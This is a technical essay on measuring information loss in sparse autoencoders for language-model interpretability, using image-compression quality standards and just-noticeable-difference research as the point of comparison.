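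AIC-3 became a full international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding — Part 3* (2026). AIC-2 also remains current, since ISO/IEC confirmed it in 2021. A planned fourth part, AIC-4, will specify numerical measures that predict what viewers would see. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) released 9,618 compressed images in *JPEG AIC2026* for developing and testing such measures. They set the distortion levels with an existing measure and left the human ratings to future studies.

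### Why no decibel value guarantees invisibility

A fixed PSNR doesn't work as a pass mark, though it would take much less work than an experiment. In *Subjective Assessment of Objective Image Quality Metrics Range Guaranteeing Visually Lossless Compression* (2023), twenty-five people lowered the JPEG quality of ten pictures step by step, switching between the original and the copy, until they saw a difference. At the last setting where they saw none, PSNR averaged 42.1 dB but ranged from 33.0 to 50.6 dB, which means the squared error varied by a factor of nearly 60. A pass mark of 42 dB would therefore reject some copies that looked identical to the original and accept others with visible damage.

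The paper recommends other measures, such as the feature similarity index (FSIM), because their values at the threshold varied less. But FSIM was between 0.9985 and 1 in every case, and it stays close to 1 for any good copy, so the small spread doesn't show that it would make a good pass mark. The paper doesn't report how much FSIM changes between a copy that passes and one that fails, which is the comparison needed to judge this.

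Lin and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They asked online workers to move a slider to the point where each of 1,008 pictures just began to flicker, and kept an average of 42 judgements per picture. They then used the average PSNR at the threshold to predict the threshold for new pictures. The predictions were off by an average of 3.1 dB for JPEG, or 31 of its 100 quality levels, and 2.5 dB for BPG, a newer codec. A neural network that used the content of each picture reduced the JPEG error to 0.5 dB, or 7 levels.

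Only about a fifth of the variance in the JPEG thresholds came from differences between pictures, and the rest came from differences between viewers and from inconsistent answers. Image researchers therefore often report the satisfied user ratio, which is the share of viewers who notice nothing at a given level of compression. The engineer decides how large that share should be.

PSNR carries some information about faint distortions. Mohammadi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between PSNR and human scores for copies within 1 JND of the original, compared with 0.40 for more distorted ones. But PSNR is far from enough to certify a particular picture. In Sneyers and colleagues' tests, one picture compressed with the AVIF codec had a PSNR of 40.95 dB and a distortion of 1.77 JND. Another had a slightly higher PSNR of 41.29 dB but a distortion of 5.21 JND.

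FVU has the same weakness, so a rule such as "99% of variance explained is lossless" would need evidence, specific to the model and layer, that no observer of interest can detect the remaining 1%.

### Who observes an activation?

The obvious candidate to replace the human observer is the rest of the model, because the later layers normally receive the activation. Unlike a person, they have almost no randomness. The same activation always gives essentially the same probabilities, and nearly any error changes them slightly. The 75% rule can't set a pass mark here because there is no threshold below which errors stop affecting the output.

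One way to rescue the rule is to add an outside judge. Suppose the judge sees a single token, drawn either from the original model's probabilities $P$ or from the spliced model's probabilities $Q$, and has to say which. The best possible judge is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_t |P(t)-Q(t)|$$

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, splicing in the reconstruction moved Sydney from 50% to 10% and Melbourne from 10% to 50%. The absolute changes sum to 0.8, so the judge is right 70% of the time. By the 75% rule the change is below one JND, even though the model's most likely answer has changed. A judge who saw many tokens could detect much smaller changes, so the result also depends on how much output the judge sees. A 75% threshold copied from vision research would look precise but have no connection to what matters.

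A second candidate is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains to read one property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is negated. A probe has a natural threshold, since its answer either changes or stays the same. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the answer is yes when $w^{\top}x + b$ is positive. If the SAE's error is $e$, and it pushes the score toward zero, the answer changes once the error grows to

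$$\alpha^* = \frac{w^{\top}x + b}{w^{\top}e}$$

times its actual size. In the toy activation from the first section, the lost component was feature 3 at strength 0.2. A probe that looks for feature 3 and requires a strength of at least 0.1 has $\alpha^* = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. It would have changed its answer at half the actual error.

The errors that affect a probe can differ from those that affect the model's later layers. A probe may read a property that the model isn't currently using, and the model may respond to something that no one has trained a probe to find. Passing with one probe is also no evidence of passing with another.

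The third candidate is the person who reads the features, but here the comparison with visual losslessness largely fails. Viewers in a flicker test can see the original, whereas people who read an SAE's code can't perceive the original activation, so they can't notice that something is missing. Additions are just as hard to spot. Jenadeleh and colleagues warn that learned image codecs may produce plausible details that were never in the picture, and a viewer needs the original to find them. A reader's confidence in a code therefore doesn't show that the code is faithful.

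### Activation plateaus

Of the three candidates, the rest of the model has the closest thing to a JND. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel found that changing an early activation in GPT-2 barely affected the final layer's activations until the change reached a certain size, after which the effect rose sharply. They called this flat region an activation plateau and found it around activations the model had produced, but not around random points with similar statistics. One explanation is that the network corrects small errors, which would help it cope with interference from superposition.

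Janiak and colleagues mapped these plateaus in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They moved gradually from one prompt's activation after the first layer to another's and measured how much the model's output changed. The activation space divided into stable regions, and the output changed little within a region but a lot at its border. Untrained models had no such regions, and the borders became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions seemed to correspond to meaning, since dissimilar prompts fell in different regions and led to different next-token predictions. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one border, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched along the way.

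Human vision shows a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which viewers could distinguish only five to seven levels of quality among 100 JPEG versions of each picture. In both cases, many different inputs are equivalent to the observer.

Where a plateau ends depends on how researchers measure it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* changed the last token's activation in steps of 0.5 and recorded when the final-layer activation had moved a distance of 20. The paper uses final-layer distance because graphs of KL divergence tend to hide the plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. An SAE near the end of a network may therefore have less room for error than one near the start.

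Plateaus also depend on which features occur together. The GPT-2 experiment used artificial activations made by replacing each active SAE feature with another that is active about as often, at the same strength. The plateaus around these were less pronounced than around real activations. Choosing replacements with roughly the same angles to the strongest feature as the originals made the plateaus more pronounced, but still less so than around real activations. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the gap. So a copy made from genuine features isn't necessarily on a plateau, and an error that is safe around one activation may not be safe around another.

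These experiments used short prompts (ten tokens in the GPT-2 study and five in the 2026 one) and changed activations at an early layer. An SAE in normal use replaces every activation in a text that may be hundreds of tokens long. In Lee and Heimersheim's curves, the harm stayed low before rising, which suggests that plateaus matter for SAE errors too. However, nobody has established a general safe distance.

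### A proposed threshold test

The following procedure is a proposal that combines AIC-3's amplified errors with the plateau experiments. It is not an established standard.

1. Choose the model, layer, texts and task. Before seeing any results, choose a measure $D$ of the change in output and a limit $\tau$ that it must not exceed.
2. For each token, find the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Run the rest of the model on $x - \alpha e$, starting at $\alpha = 0$ and increasing $\alpha$ in small steps.
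3. Record the token's threshold $\alpha^*$, the smallest $\alpha$ at which $D$ exceeds $\tau$.
4. Report the share of tokens with $\alpha^*$ above 1, separately for each task, along with the spread of $\alpha^*$ and the worst cases.

At $\alpha = 1$ the model receives the SAE's copy, and at $\alpha = 2$ it receives a copy with twice the error, much as in AIC-3. A token with a threshold of 1.05 only just passes, while one with a threshold of 3 passes by a wide margin. AIC-3 amplifies errors because human viewers need help detecting faint ones. A computer can measure any change in the output directly, so the amplification here serves to show how close the copy is to the edge of a plateau. Someone running the test should also splice in all the tokens' copies at once, since errors that are harmless one at a time may do damage together.

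The measure $D$ should compare the spliced model with the original model, not with the correct answer. The AIC-3 standard similarly compares a compressed picture with its original. ISO/IEC distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely a picture matches its source, from appeal, which is how pleasing it looks. Sharpening can make a copy more appealing than the original, but never more faithful. In these terms, the ScopeSAE reconstructions were more appealing than the original model but less faithful to it.

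The hardest choice is $\tau$. For a task with definite answers, the limit can be a change of answer. For general text, one option is the largest change that users already accept for another reason, such as the change caused by running the model with less precise numbers to save memory. Any single limit is open to dispute, and the choice can decide which SAE looks better. Suppose SAE A causes a KL divergence of 0.05 nats at every token, while SAE B causes 5 nats at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere.

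| | Mean KL divergence | Tokens below a limit of 0.02 nats | Tokens below a limit of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.05 nats | 0% | 100% |
| SAE B | 0.05 nats | 99% | 99% |

The mean does not distinguish the two, and their ranking reverses from one limit to the other, so it is better to report the share of tokens that pass at each of a range of limits, much as image researchers plot the satisfied user ratio against compression.

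The test also needs a control that uses realistic random errors of the same length as the SAE's, such as Lee and Heimersheim's differences between unrelated activations. If these pass just as often, the SAE has benefited from a wide plateau, and the directions of its errors are not especially harmless.

Even if 3,000 independently chosen tokens all pass, there could still be a million failures in every billion tokens. The true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but that is only the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so a realistic test would need more than 3,000.

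### Where the comparison breaks down

A pass at one layer doesn't carry over to several layers at once, so SAEs that will be used together need to be tested together. Each SAE in a stack receives activations that earlier reconstructions have disturbed, and these may no longer lie on the plateaus where the separate tests took place. Chen and colleagues found that loss rose steeply as they added SAEs to Llama-3.1-8B, which shows how quickly the damage can build up.

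A pass mark may also fail to hold when researchers intervene on the model. Mohammadi and colleagues stress that a JND depends on display size, viewing distance and lighting, so a report of one should state the conditions. For an SAE, the conditions include leaving the activation otherwise alone. But researchers often use SAEs to intervene, for example by removing or strengthening a feature. That can move an activation toward the edge of its stable region, where a previously harmless error might push it out. The editor who adjusts a picture's colours takes a similar risk and needs extra fidelity for the same reason. A threshold test for an SAE that people will use in interventions should therefore include those interventions.

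An average can hide damage within a single picture as well as across many. As compression increases, viewers first notice damage in particular places, which *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) calls JND-critical regions. People in the study clicked on these places in 300 pictures. A copy can be flawless almost everywhere and still fail because of one face or one line of text. For a language model, the equivalent could be losing the word "not" in a long contract. If an SAE preserves the other 999 tokens, 99.9% of the tokens are below the threshold, but the summary of the contract is wrong.

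### Diagnostic acceptability

Medical imaging has a standard that suits SAEs better. A compressed scan is diagnostically acceptable, or diagnostically lossless, if doctors can diagnose from it as well as from the original. To test this, researchers ask radiologists to diagnose the same cases from original and compressed scans, and compare the answers with a diagnosis from another source, such as a biopsy. The result applies only to the kind of scan and the condition tested, because compression that leaves a broken bone obvious might hide a small lung nodule.

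This standard can be looser or stricter than visual losslessness. A radiologist may see that a scan is slightly blurred and still reach the right diagnosis. Mohammadi and colleagues note that in medical imaging, even distortions too small to see can have practical consequences.

The equivalent for an SAE is to state what information the summary has to preserve and test whether it does. In the earlier example, the model records whether a password has appeared. A researcher could write pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain the password, end each with a request that depends on it, and compare the original model's responses with the spliced model's. The test should count missed passwords and false alarms separately, because one mistake may be much more serious than the other.

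The comparison should also be made question by question. Suppose the original model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the spliced model answers 940. The drop of one percentage point could come from 10 new mistakes, or from 30 new mistakes and 20 corrections. In the second case the SAE has changed 50 answers, and anyone using it to explain the original model would be wrong about all 50.

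A diagnostic trial takes more work than computing a single score, and researchers have to repeat it for each new use. They also have to know what to look for. Radiologists can check compressed scans for nodules because they know that nodules matter, but no one has a complete list of what a language model's activations contain.

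## Finding what the summary left out

A diagnostic trial can only test for information that somebody thought of in advance, but researchers can also examine the reconstruction error. An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus the error, so anything missing from the reconstruction must be in the error. However, most papers reduce the error vectors to a single average, which barely changes when a rare concept goes missing.

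### What a rare feature adds to the error

Suppose a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a component of squared length $a^2$ to each of them. If the SAE drops this component and reconstructs everything else as before, the mean squared error rises by

$$\Delta\mathrm{MSE} = p\,a^2$$

provided that the lost component is unrelated to the rest of the error.

If a feature occurs in 1 token per 100,000 and carries 10% of the variance in those tokens, dropping it raises the FVU by 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million. An SAE's FVU would rise from 5% to 5.0001%, and its SNR would fall by about 0.0001 dB.

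A change this small is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. If per-token FVU has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, an average over 200,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006 points, more than 50 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take about 625 million independent tokens.

The same product, $p\,a^2$, affects which features an SAE learns, because training on squared error rewards each dictionary entry for the error it removes. A feature that occurs in 1 token in 10 and carries 0.1% of the variance removes 100 times as much error as the rare one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work at Anthropic in which the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food predicted whether an SAE learned a feature for it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and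 Kirkby, 2025) cites another Anthropic example, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The copies may still preserve something about the other boroughs through broader features, such as one for London, but nobody reading the code would see which borough the text was about.

### What the error consists of

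Engels and colleagues studied the errors of 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and left out the early tokens, which are easier to reconstruct. This gave them about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they used 150,000 of these to find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation,

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

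and tested the prediction on the rest.

For the toy activation from the first section, an SAE that always drops feature 3 has error $(d_3^{\top}x)\,d_3$, which is a linear function of the activation $x$. Directions that an SAE consistently leaves out therefore show up in the part of the error that a single matrix can predict from $x$. Errors that depend on which other features are active are harder to predict this way.

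The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and typically about half. A separate linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error vectors were predictable. The Gemma Scope copies were about 10% too short, and a copy that points in the right direction but has 90% of the right length has an error of exactly $0.1x$. If that were the only cause, the predicted error would be parallel to the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

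Engels and colleagues add the predicted error back to the copy and call the error that remains nonlinear error. If an SAE has an FVU of 20% and the matrix predicts half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is 10%. At the middle layers they studied in the two Gemma models, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, so wider dictionaries improved the copies by reducing the error that the matrix could predict. At other layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, and it also fell when SAEs used more active features.

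Adding either part of the error back to the copy improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part affects predictions too. Its contents are less clear. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The FVU was 54% on the linear half and 59% on the nonlinear half, and features from the linear half scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability tests. They conclude that nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. The differences are modest, though, and the new SAE still explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear half.

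A rare missing feature could also end up in the nonlinear part of the error, even if it is an ordinary direction, because the matrix $B$ has to fit all tokens at once and nearly all activity along that direction comes from other features. If the variance were spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, the best matrix would predict only about 0.4% of the lost component in the earlier example. One such feature would barely change the FVU, but 100,000 of them would add 10 percentage points. However, if learnable features like these made up much of the nonlinear error, that error should have shrunk as dictionaries grew. At the middle layers it did not, so any such features must be too rare for even the largest dictionaries tested to have learned many of them.

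### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues had already found signs of a floor. With $D$ features in the dictionary, their results fit a curve of the form

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D) = c + A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

in which the second term shrinks as the dictionary grows but the constant $c$ does not. They speculated that part of each activation has a denser structure than SAE features can capture, perhaps something like Gaussian noise.

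The persistent nonlinear error may account for much of this constant. When Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain as well. This extrapolates to dictionaries nobody has trained and assumes a fixed L0.

A poor encoder doesn't seem to be the cause. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a search for better codes with the same number of active features. This lowered total FVU by 3–5% and left nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They had somewhat more success with SAEs from the preceding attention and MLP components, whose outputs predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

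Gao and colleagues' guess about dense structure has some indirect support. Many SAEs have features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected these were artefacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions these features span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B's layer 25, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect. Some of the dense features tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others helped set the model's confidence in its predictions.

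Signals like these are hard to fit into a sparse code because they take up some of its few active features on a large share of tokens. Each signal often needs two dictionary entries, one for each end of the line, because feature strengths can't be negative. These signals show that activations have dense structure, but because the SAE did learn them, they don't show that such structure makes up the constant error.

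Training an SAE on a narrower range of text can also reduce the error. Suppose a medical concept occurs in 1 token per 100,000 of general text, and only in medical documents, which make up 1% of that text. Within medical documents it occurs in 1 token per 1,000, so learning it reduces the average error 100 times as much for an SAE trained only on these documents. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. Compared with Gemma Scope SAEs on medical text, theirs explained 15–20% more of the variance, and a smaller share of their error was linearly predictable. They also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which suggests that the improvement came from the linearly predictable part of the error.

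The comparison favours the medical SAEs, because they were trained on the kind of text used in the test, including its question format. It is still good evidence that a general-purpose dictionary leaves out learnable medical content. For example, the medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. But anyone using a specialised dictionary has to choose the domain first, and the dictionary's low error in that domain is weak evidence about its error on other text.

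### Equal errors can preserve different information

Even for common concepts, L0 and squared error don't determine what survives. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for linear readouts, which are formulas that predict some property from an activation. The readouts use ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. If the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations and $y$ lists the property's value for each one, the readout's weights are

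$$w = (X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its predictions, $Xw$, depend linearly on $y$, so they can be written as $K_X\,y$, with a matrix $K_X$ that is the same for every property. Fitting a new readout to the copies $\hat{X}$ gives predictions $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$. The distortion for that property is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

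$$\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\rVert^2 = y^{\top}\!A\,y, \qquad A = (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})^{\top}(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})$$

FVU is one number, but the matrix $A$ gives a separate distortion for every property that a readout might predict. Reducing $A$ to one number requires choosing a weight for each property.

Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error but preserve different readouts. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A copies them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), while SAE B copies them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one feature per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. Fit a readout with $\lambda = 0.5$ for a property that is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). On the originals, it predicts 0.5 for (1, 0), because the penalty pulls predictions toward zero. When refit on each SAE's copies, it predicts 0.69 for SAE A and 0.5 for SAE B, so only SAE B preserves this readout.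 The result is reversed for a property that is 0 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1).

Deshpande's training method adds the average readout distortion, estimated with random properties, to the usual squared error. The squared error is still needed because rotating all the copies together wouldn't change any refitted readout's predictions, but would give the language model activations it can't use.

Giving every property equal weight makes weak directions matter more, but doesn't necessarily rank them above strong ones. Deshpande shows this in a simplified model where a copy can keep only a few perpendicular directions. If $\sigma^2$ is a direction's total squared size across the activations, omitting it adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error, but only $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\lambda)\big)^2$ to the readout distortion. With $n\lambda = 1$, omitting directions with $\sigma^2$ of 100 and 1 adds 100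 and 1 to the squared error, and 0.98 and 0.25 to the readout distortion. The stronger direction still comes first, unless someone gives the weaker one about four times as much weight. In an experiment with synthetic data, specifying a family of weak signals in advance reduced their median distortion by 25%, with no sign of higher reconstruction error.

The language model test used three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and about 31 active per token. The SAEs in each pair differed only in the added term. The term reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4% on new text, and squared error was also very slightly lower. The gain was uneven across the random properties tested, with clearly lower distortion for 67–69% of them and clearly higher distortion for 9–10%.

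The gain didn't carry over to every other test. On general text, splicing in the new copies gave a KL divergence 1–3% lower than splicing in the ordinary SAEs' copies. But accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on indirect object identification, where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features did slightly worse with the new SAE.

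These results are compatible because a refitted readout, unlike the model's own weights, can adjust to the copy. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) gives a simple case near the model's output. If a fixed readout scales one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the output scores as an equal error in the second.

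Deshpande's method shows that a summary can preserve more information without using more features. It does little for very rare concepts, however, because it still averages distortion over tokens. Protecting a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would require naming it in advance and giving it extra weight.

### Probing activations, codes and copies

If someone can name a concept, a probe can test directly whether the SAE has kept it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. They compared probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations with probes on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average strengths differed most between the two classes.

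They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. To make the comparison realistic, they tested whether a researcher who chose among methods using validation data would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them gave no average benefit when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did at least as well as SAE probes with mislabelled training data, and better when the test text differed from the training text.

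A poor result from a probe on the code doesn't prove that the SAE lost the information. When Kantamneni and colleagues used a single SAE feature to detect the phrase "living room", its AUC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Other features that the probe didn't use might still have contained information about the French phrase.

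Better reconstruction scores have not clearly made SAEs more useful for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months and found that newer designs performed slightly better on probing tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the research, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

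Probing the copies gives more direct evidence of loss, because the probe can use everything the decoder puts back. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind probed them for harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The other datasets included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

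A linear probe on the activations had an AUC above 0.999, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes limited to a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but less well on unfamiliar ones. The table shows how much AUC fell when the probe used the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
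|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rises from less than 0.1% to about 5%. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE preserved information about harmful intent almost perfectly.

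Smith and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the copies lose relevant information. That is plausible, but they used a new probe for the copies, which may have relied on signals that happened to work only for the training prompts. Training a probe on copies of the unfamiliar prompts and testing it on copies of similar prompts would help separate the two explanations. If that probe were nearly perfect, it would show that the copies still contain the information.

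Researchers disagree about how much the results for small sets of features reveal. In an exchange about the DeepMind work, Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not give probes that generalise better, because a concept such as harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic features. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a large gap still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks' objection is strong against using these probes to measure completeness, but much weaker against the test on copies, which doesn't limit the probe to a few features.

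Neither study trained probes on the error itself, so they can't show where the missing information went.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think results like these provide little evidence about the best use of SAEs, which is discovering concepts. In a probing task, the researcher already knows the concept and can train a probe for it directly. But a probe can't provide a list of candidates when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter. They cite a study that used SAEs to find what predicted people's preferences between chatbot responses. The study found preferences that nobody had specified in advance, including one for toxic responses.

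Peng and colleagues argue that gaps in an SAE are less damaging when it is used to generate hypotheses, because researchers can check each hypothesis without the SAE. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines themselves and test this. A feature that misses half of the protest headlines would be a bad detector, but it could still lead them to the right hypothesis.

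Checking works better for unreliable features than for missing ones, because it can expose a false suggestion but can't reveal a concept that no feature suggested. If the dictionary lacks a feature, someone looking for new hypotheses about headlines loses one idea. The omission matters more in auditing a model for dangerous behaviour, which Peng and colleagues also list as a use for SAEs, because the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model has none.

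### Inspecting an error

The evidence above suggests a practical, three-step way to examine an SAE's errors. Each step starts from saved activations, copies and errors for text that the SAE wasn't trained on.

Researchers can probe for named concepts by collecting examples with and without each concept, instead of waiting for it to turn up in ordinary text. They can then train the same kind of linear probe on the activations, the copies reconstructed from the summary, and the reconstruction errors, and test all three probes on both familiar and unfamiliar text.

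| Activations | Copies | Errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe works | Probe works | Probe fails | The copy preserves the concept |
| Probe works | Probe fails | Probe works | The copy has lost the concept |
| Probe works | Probe works | Probe works | The copy may be distorted, or the concept may be partly lost |
| Probe works | Probe fails | Probe fails | Reading the concept may require both parts together |
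| Probe fails | Any result | Any result | The test can't show whether the SAE lost the concept |

A successful probe on the errors is not enough to show that the copies lost information. If every copy were 10% too short, each error would be a tenth of the original activation, and a probe could read the same information from the errors, the copies and the originals.

The original probe can show how much of the signal has moved into the error. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, its weights $w$ give

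$$w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\hat{x} + w^{\top}e$$

Suppose the probe's average score on the activations is 4 points higher when the concept is present. If the copies account for 1 point of that difference and the errors for 3, the copies keep a quarter of the signal the probe uses.

**2. Error by token frequency.** Grouping tokens by how common they are in the SAE's training text, and reporting content FVU for each group, can reveal high error on rare tokens that the overall average would hide. Common words can also express rare concepts, so the breakdown is worth repeating by topic, language and document type. These extra breakdowns matter most beyond the first few layers, where Engels and colleagues found that a token's identity predicted the size of its error much less well than the full activation did.

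**3. Listing the worst-reconstructed tokens.** Researchers can rank tokens by their error relative to the variance and, separately, by the KL divergence when the reconstruction replaces the activation, then read the highest-ranked ones in context. A small SAE can help choose the text, because Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as small ones. Subtracting the error size that a linear probe predicts for each activation also helps, because the list then includes tokens with unexpectedly large errors as well as those that are always hard to reconstruct.

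The rare feature from the start of this section could still be missing from the list. Suppose tokens typically have an FVU of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and losing the feature raises the FVU of its tokens to about 30%. Roughly one token in six would have an FVU at least that high.

Averaging the errors of tokens that share the feature would make it much easier to find. About 2 million tokens of ordinary text should contain 20 examples. If the rest of their error points in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks its squared length from 20% of the variance to 1%, while the shared missing component stays at 10%. Researchers who can name the concept can find those 20 tokens by searching the text. Otherwise, they could group tokens whose errors point in similar directions and read each group for a common theme, though with this much unrelated error, a group of 20 among 2 million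 tokens would be hard to pick out.

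## Checking the features that people read

Two SAEs can use different features and still reconstruct every activation identically, and none of the measurements discussed so far would distinguish between them. People read an SAE's code directly, rather than just the decoded output as with a JPEG, so even a perfect reconstruction is of little use to them if the features are misleading.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a network that stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. When the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE for this arrangement gives the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which the decoder turns back into the activation with zero error. But someone reading the code would think that the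 first concept was the strongest, when it was the weakest, and that the third was absent. In their simplified setting, Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the true concepts if these are so rare that two almost never occur together, but they find no such guarantee in general.

### Low error and natural appearance

As Mencattini and colleagues recount, Blau and Michaeli showed in 2019 that an image codec can have a low rate and low distortion and still produce pictures that look wrong. Suppose a code records that a patch contains fine hair but not where each strand lies, so each pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100. The decoder with the lowest mean squared error returns the average, 50, for every such pixel. Its error is 2,500, and the hair becomes a grey blur. A decoder that uses the same bits and picks 0 or 100 at random can draw plausible hair, but half of its values are off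 by 100, so its mean squared error is 5,000, twice as high.

If the code recorded where the strands were, the decoder's output could be both accurate and natural. At low rates the code leaves this information out, so the two goals conflict, and engineers have to treat natural appearance as a third quantity beside rate and distortion.

### The price of features with one meaning

For SAEs, Mencattini and colleagues propose polysemanticity as the third quantity. A feature is monosemantic if it stands for one concept and polysemantic if it mixes several. If the true concept directions $v_\ell$ are known, the polysemanticity of a dictionary with $m$ features is

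$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A feature that points exactly along a concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The smallest L0 that an SAE can achieve now depends on the limits set for both squared error and $P$. For any data, tightening either limit raises this minimum or leaves it unchanged, because a tighter limit can only rule out SAEs.

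To calculate the price, Mencattini and colleagues make strong assumptions. Concepts are perpendicular, each is either absent or present at strength one, and each feature adds whole concepts to the copy. If every feature stands for a single concept and is active only when that concept is present, then

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}]$$

where $D$ is the mean squared error and $R$ is L0. Each concept in an activation either has an active feature, which adds one to the count, or is missing from the copy, which adds one to the squared error. Real activations have no such one-for-one exchange, because strengths vary. A concept at strength 3 would remove 9 units of error for one active feature.

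Polysemantic features can do better than this identity allows. For example, if two concepts, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens, an SAE with two features, at most one of which can be active at a time, could learn one feature for each concept. It could instead learn one feature that adds A and B together when both are present, and another that adds A when A occurs alone.

| A and B occur together on | Features | L0 | Squared error | Polysemanticity |
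|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of tokens | A, B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 8% of tokens | A with B, A alone | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1% of tokens | A, B | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1% of tokens | A with B, A alone | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

When the concepts usually occur together, the mixed dictionary has a lower L0 and a lower error than an SAE with one feature per concept. That SAE could match the mixed dictionary's error only by letting both features be active at once, which would double its L0 to 0.20. When the concepts rarely occur together, the mixed dictionary's error is nine times as high as that SAE's.

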